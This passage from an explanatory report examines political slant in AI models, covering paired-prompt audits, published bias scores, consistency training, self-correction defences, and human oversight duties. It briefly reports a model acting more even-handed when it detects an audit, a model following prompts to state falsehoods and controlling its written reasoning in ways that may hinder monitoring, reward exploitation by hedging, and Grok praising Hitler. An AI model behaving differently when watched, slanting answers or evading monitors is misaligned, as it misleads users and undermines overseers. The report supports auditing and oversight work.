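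Supporters of a menu can reply that people already choose their newspapers, and that removing the menu wouldn't remove the slant. Models tend to shift towards a user's apparent politics anyway, so without a menu, users may often get a hidden slant instead of one they chose.

Hall's research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer gives some support to the first design, in which every user sees a neutral answer before any partisan one. Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones, and Republicans preferred the opposite, but both groups liked neutral answers best. Hall suggests that companies test whether people learn more when they choose a perspective or when the model adapts to them without telling them. Such a test should also check whether users ever choose a perspective they disagree with, because the menu can expose them to other views only if they do.

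## Can technical checks and human oversight limit the slant?

Publishing a prompt does little good unless somebody tests how it affects a model's answers. Testers usually send the model matching requests about opposing political subjects and compare the replies.

### Paired prompts, step by step

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, matched 50 left-wing subjects with right-wing counterparts. One pair was labour unions and the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses. A tester could use that pair as follows (the answers are invented):

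1. Ask the model for a paragraph on how bad labour unions are. In a separate conversation, make the same request about the Chamber of Commerce.
2. Compare engagement. The model lists four specific harms for the Chamber, but for unions it only remarks that they have critics.
3. Compare caveats. The paragraph on unions ends with two sentences about higher wages, while the one on the Chamber has no such ending.
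4. Compare tone. Unions "have sometimes resisted change", but the Chamber "has fought to block it".
5. Ask how good each one is, then repeat everything with the other 49 pairs.

Asking for both praise and criticism helps distinguish bias from a difference in knowledge. A model that has more information about the Chamber would write a fuller answer about it both times, while a model that is biased towards unions will write more when praising unions and when criticising the Chamber. The other pairs help because one organisation may really have done more harm than the other, but such differences are unlikely to favour the same side 50 times.

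An answer can look reasonable when read alone. When Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it gave ten numbered charges. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and limited its criticism to particular laws, movements and interpretations. Someone who read only the second answer might call it careful, without seeing that the model doesn't always take such care.

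The same method would work for personas. An operator could run all the pairs with and without the persona and compare the results.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Its main score, even-handedness, is the share of pairs in which the model engages equally well with both sides. Separate scores measure how often the model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

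In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude's scores have since risen:

- Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), from April, gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, gives 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user.
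- Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), from October, gives 99% for the three Claude 5.5 models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the 2025 answers, including its own. Anthropic checked this by having GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Agreement between models is reassuring only if they don't share blind spots. The models also sometimes differ in what they count as fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the prompt had asked.

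For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 then graded each answer individually from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

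The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI appears to have published no comparable figures for its newer models.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates how common bias is in the political ones. Anthropic found that about 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touch on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's users are similar, 0.01% of all answers would be about 0.17% of the political ones, which is still low.

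Neither company reports results for a model with an ideological persona. Anthropic tests Claude without a system prompt and with the prompt from its own app, but notes in a footnote to its 2025 post that customers who build on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values. A score of 99% is weak evidence that a chatbot another company has built on the same model is even-handed, because a model can be even-handed by default and still readily follow a slanted prompt. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 followed instructions in system prompts to state falsehoods more often than other recent Claude models did, when it judged the harm to be low.

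Models also tend to infer who is asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel found with questionnaires. A model that detects that a paired prompt is an audit might answer more evenly than it would in ordinary use.

### The same models on a harder test

Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's prompt pairs and a test of their own. Their test had 1,000 paired requests, made by combining 50 pairs of subjects, four judgements (good, bad, right and wrong) and five wordings. GPT-5.5 graded the answers to this second test for balance, by comparing the tone and framing of the two answers in each pair, and for helpfulness, by scoring each answer separately.

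| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Balance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Models that score around 90% on Anthropic's test score around 40% for balance when rated by Phan and colleagues' judge. This is probably mainly because Anthropic's test checks for equal engagement, while the judge checks for any of 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as doubting one side's claims more than the other's. Both results can be right, but a company that quotes only the Anthropic score leaves out much of the slant that the judge checks for.

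The two new scores also have weaknesses. The balance score measures how much the answers differ, but not which side benefits, so a model that favoured the left on half the topics and the right on the other half would also score badly. The helpfulness score is an average over single answers, so 50% could mean partial help for both sides or full help for one side and none for the other.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

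The last row of the table shows the results of consistency training, which Phan and colleagues applied to Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. The training used only about 1,000 prompts. Half of them taught balance. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. It then placed Qwen's answers between these two on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the training gave the highest reward to a 3:

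reward = balance × helpfulness

Because the two parts are multiplied, a perfectly balanced but unhelpful answer scores zero. For the other half of the prompts, the scoring rewarded direct, substantial answers and penalised hedging.

Phan and colleagues rewarded both balance and helpfulness because a model can exploit either reward on its own. A model rewarded only for balance can hedge about everything, while one rewarded only for helpfulness can argue whatever the prompt suggests and give a slanted answer.

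When the team gave Claude Opus 4.7 a system prompt with the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its app, balance rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Many answers that had been fully helpful became only partly helpful.

The training affected more than tone. In a test of policy preferences, Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on an axis where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Phan and colleagues see this as more centrist but warn that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily what most people want. The model also had to choose between outcomes for different groups of people. The weight its choices gave to people with other political outlooks differed from the weight they gave to moderates by an average factor of about 28 before training and about 5 after.

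Personas may have introduced an error into the training. Gemini was told to take each side when writing the left-leaning and right-leaning answers, and agents that play partisans often exaggerate. If Gemini exaggerated the right-leaning answers more than the left-leaning ones, the midpoint between them would be too far to the right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that any such imbalance carries over into the trained model's neutral position.

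Consistency training would probably not stop a model from acting as a debating partner. Many of the test's requests ask for one side of an argument ("Argue that..."), and the trained model became much more likely to comply with them. The training may interfere more with simulating a voter, because real voters treat their own party more favourably than the other one, and the training penalises that difference. The main experiments assigned no personas, so they don't settle the question. A follow-up experiment could give the trained and untrained models the same conservative and progressive personas and compare how far each model's answers shift.

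### Removing the slant from a summary

Panchagnula and colleagues tried to remove slant while the model works. Slanted requests had cut the average neutrality of their models' summaries of Congress from 4.24 to about 1.7 on a five-point scale. They tested three remedies:

- **Instructions before writing.** The model identifies the policy, lists the arguments for and against it, plans an opening that "strips away the requested ideological framing", and states that it will be neutral. This brought the average back to about 4.2.
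- **Further training.** The model learns from pairs of summaries to prefer the better one. The average was about 4.0, but Qwen3.5-9B reached only 3.08.
- **Self-correction.** The model writes a draft, reviews it as an "internal auditor", and rewrites it using the review. The team used this against jailbreaks, and the final summaries averaged about 4.5, or 4.56 with the extra instructions.

The paper's headline result compares that score of 4.56 with the score for ordinary slanted requests. It is fairer to compare it with the first drafts written in response to the jailbreaks, which averaged about 2.5, or 3.5 with the extra instructions. The improvement is still large by this comparison.

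The corrected summaries also scored higher for neutrality than summaries from a neutral request (4.24), and their accuracy and coverage returned to roughly the same level as those summaries. The correction may also remove some of the models' default lean, or the judge, another language model, may give higher scores to text that visibly presents both sides. Human ratings could help determine which explanation is right. The main drawback of self-correction is that the model has to run three times for every summary.

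This defence is designed to remove the point of view that the user asked for, so unlike consistency training, it would block a debating partner or a simulated voter. That suits a tool that offers neutral summaries of Congress, but not one that helps students practise debating. Operators should therefore apply it to particular tasks rather than to a whole product.

The defence also depends on the operator being honest. It protects the operator's product from slanted requests, but an operator who wants a slant can leave the defence out.

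Checks on a model's internal calculations have a similar limit. Hu and colleagues trained their probes on about 10,000 statements across 17 topics. Such a probe could in principle detect a slant while a model is writing, but only someone with access to the model's weights can run it, which rules out most outside auditors of commercial models. A probe that detects partisan statements might also flag text in which a model is only quoting a politician.

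### What human oversight involves

"Human oversight" can mean anything from a glance at a finished report to the power to shut down a system. For an agent that handles political material, it should include at least five things.

The first check is to have someone other than the writer approve prompt changes. Because harmless-looking text can carry a slant, the reviewer should also see paired-prompt test results from before and after the change.

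People also need to review samples of the system's output. At Anthropic's rates, 1,000 random conversations would include about 58 that touch on politics and five about elections or voting, too few to detect a modest slant. Reviewers should deliberately select political conversations and count errors separately for each side, because overall accuracy can hide errors in opposite directions.

Reviewers of agents that analyse data or do research need the full work log, including analyses the agent tried and dropped. The code and results in the log are more useful than the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic reports that, of the models it has tested, Mythos 5.1 is among the most able to control what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

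The person on duty needs a clear rule for when to stop the agent and the authority to do so without a manager's approval, because an agent that posts in public can do most of its damage within hours.

Finally, people need a way to appeal. If a moderation agent removes someone's post, a person should review the decision, or at least a model without the same persona should. Appeals work only for people who know that a decision affected them, so they don't help someone who got a subtly slanted answer from a chatbot.

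### What xAI promised

In May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, review employees' changes to them, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. Grok still praised Hitler less than two months later.

Outsiders don't know whether anyone reviewed the July update, so xAI may have kept its promise. Either way, the promise was too narrow, because it covered employees' edits to the prompt but not updates that could restore old instructions by accident. Testing the updated bot on a few hundred hostile posts before release would have been a better safeguard than reading a prompt whose riskiest lines were mostly about style.

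Monitoring also worked too slowly, because xAI didn't take Grok offline until the evening after the update.

### The EU's human-oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them properly. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

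The act's list of high-risk systems includes those intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It would cover a chatbot that a party uses to win over voters, but not tools that only help organise a campaign and whose output voters never see directly.

Much of what this section covers falls outside that category. A general assistant with a hidden conservative persona isn't covered unless someone intends it to affect votes, which is hard to prove. Moderating political posts and analysing immigration data aren't on the list of political uses either. The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed it for these systems to 2 December 2027, so it will not cover elections before then.

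### Why one finished output is not enough

Rules like these depend on a competent person being able to tell when something is wrong with an output. The evidence on whether people can spot political slant is discouraging. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, most of the expert reviewers' verdicts on the persona-driven analyses were favourable, and only about half of the people who chatted with Fisher and colleagues' biased models noticed the bias.

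There is some evidence that people can recognise political slant in language models. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. But recognising a general lean from many people's ratings is easier than deciding whether one report is slanted. Slant is also easier to recognise in answers to openly political questions than in the choice of a statistical method.

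A reviewer can learn little about an agent's slant from one output. Suppose the data on a policy are ambiguous, so that a fair agent would conclude in 50% of its analyses that the policy failed, while a slanted agent would do so in 70%. A single report that the policy failed is only 1.4 times as likely to come from the slanted agent as from the fair one, which is very weak evidence. But if the reviewer runs the agent 100 times, a fair agent would reach that conclusion about 50 times, give or take 5, so a count of 70 would be very hard to explain by chance.

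It is hard to know whether a fair agent would reach 50%. Opposing personas can help: a reviewer gives the same data and question to one agent that expects the policy to have failed and another that expects it to have worked. If their estimates are similar, the result probably doesn't depend on the analyst's politics. If they disagree, the reviewer can compare their logs to find the choice that led to the different estimates and judge it on its merits. The m-value quantifies this kind of comparison.

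This approach also works for writing. A progressive and a conservative persona could each list what a summary of a debate leaves out, and a person could check both lists against the transcript. That is much easier than judging whether the summary feels balanced. A blanket defence against personas would block this good use of them.

Comparing personas can't reveal a slant they share. Both agents run on the same model, and if its default lean pulls the conservative persona to the left, the midpoint between them will also be too far left. The reviewer still needs to compare their output with something from outside the model, such as the original transcript or the answers of real conservatives.
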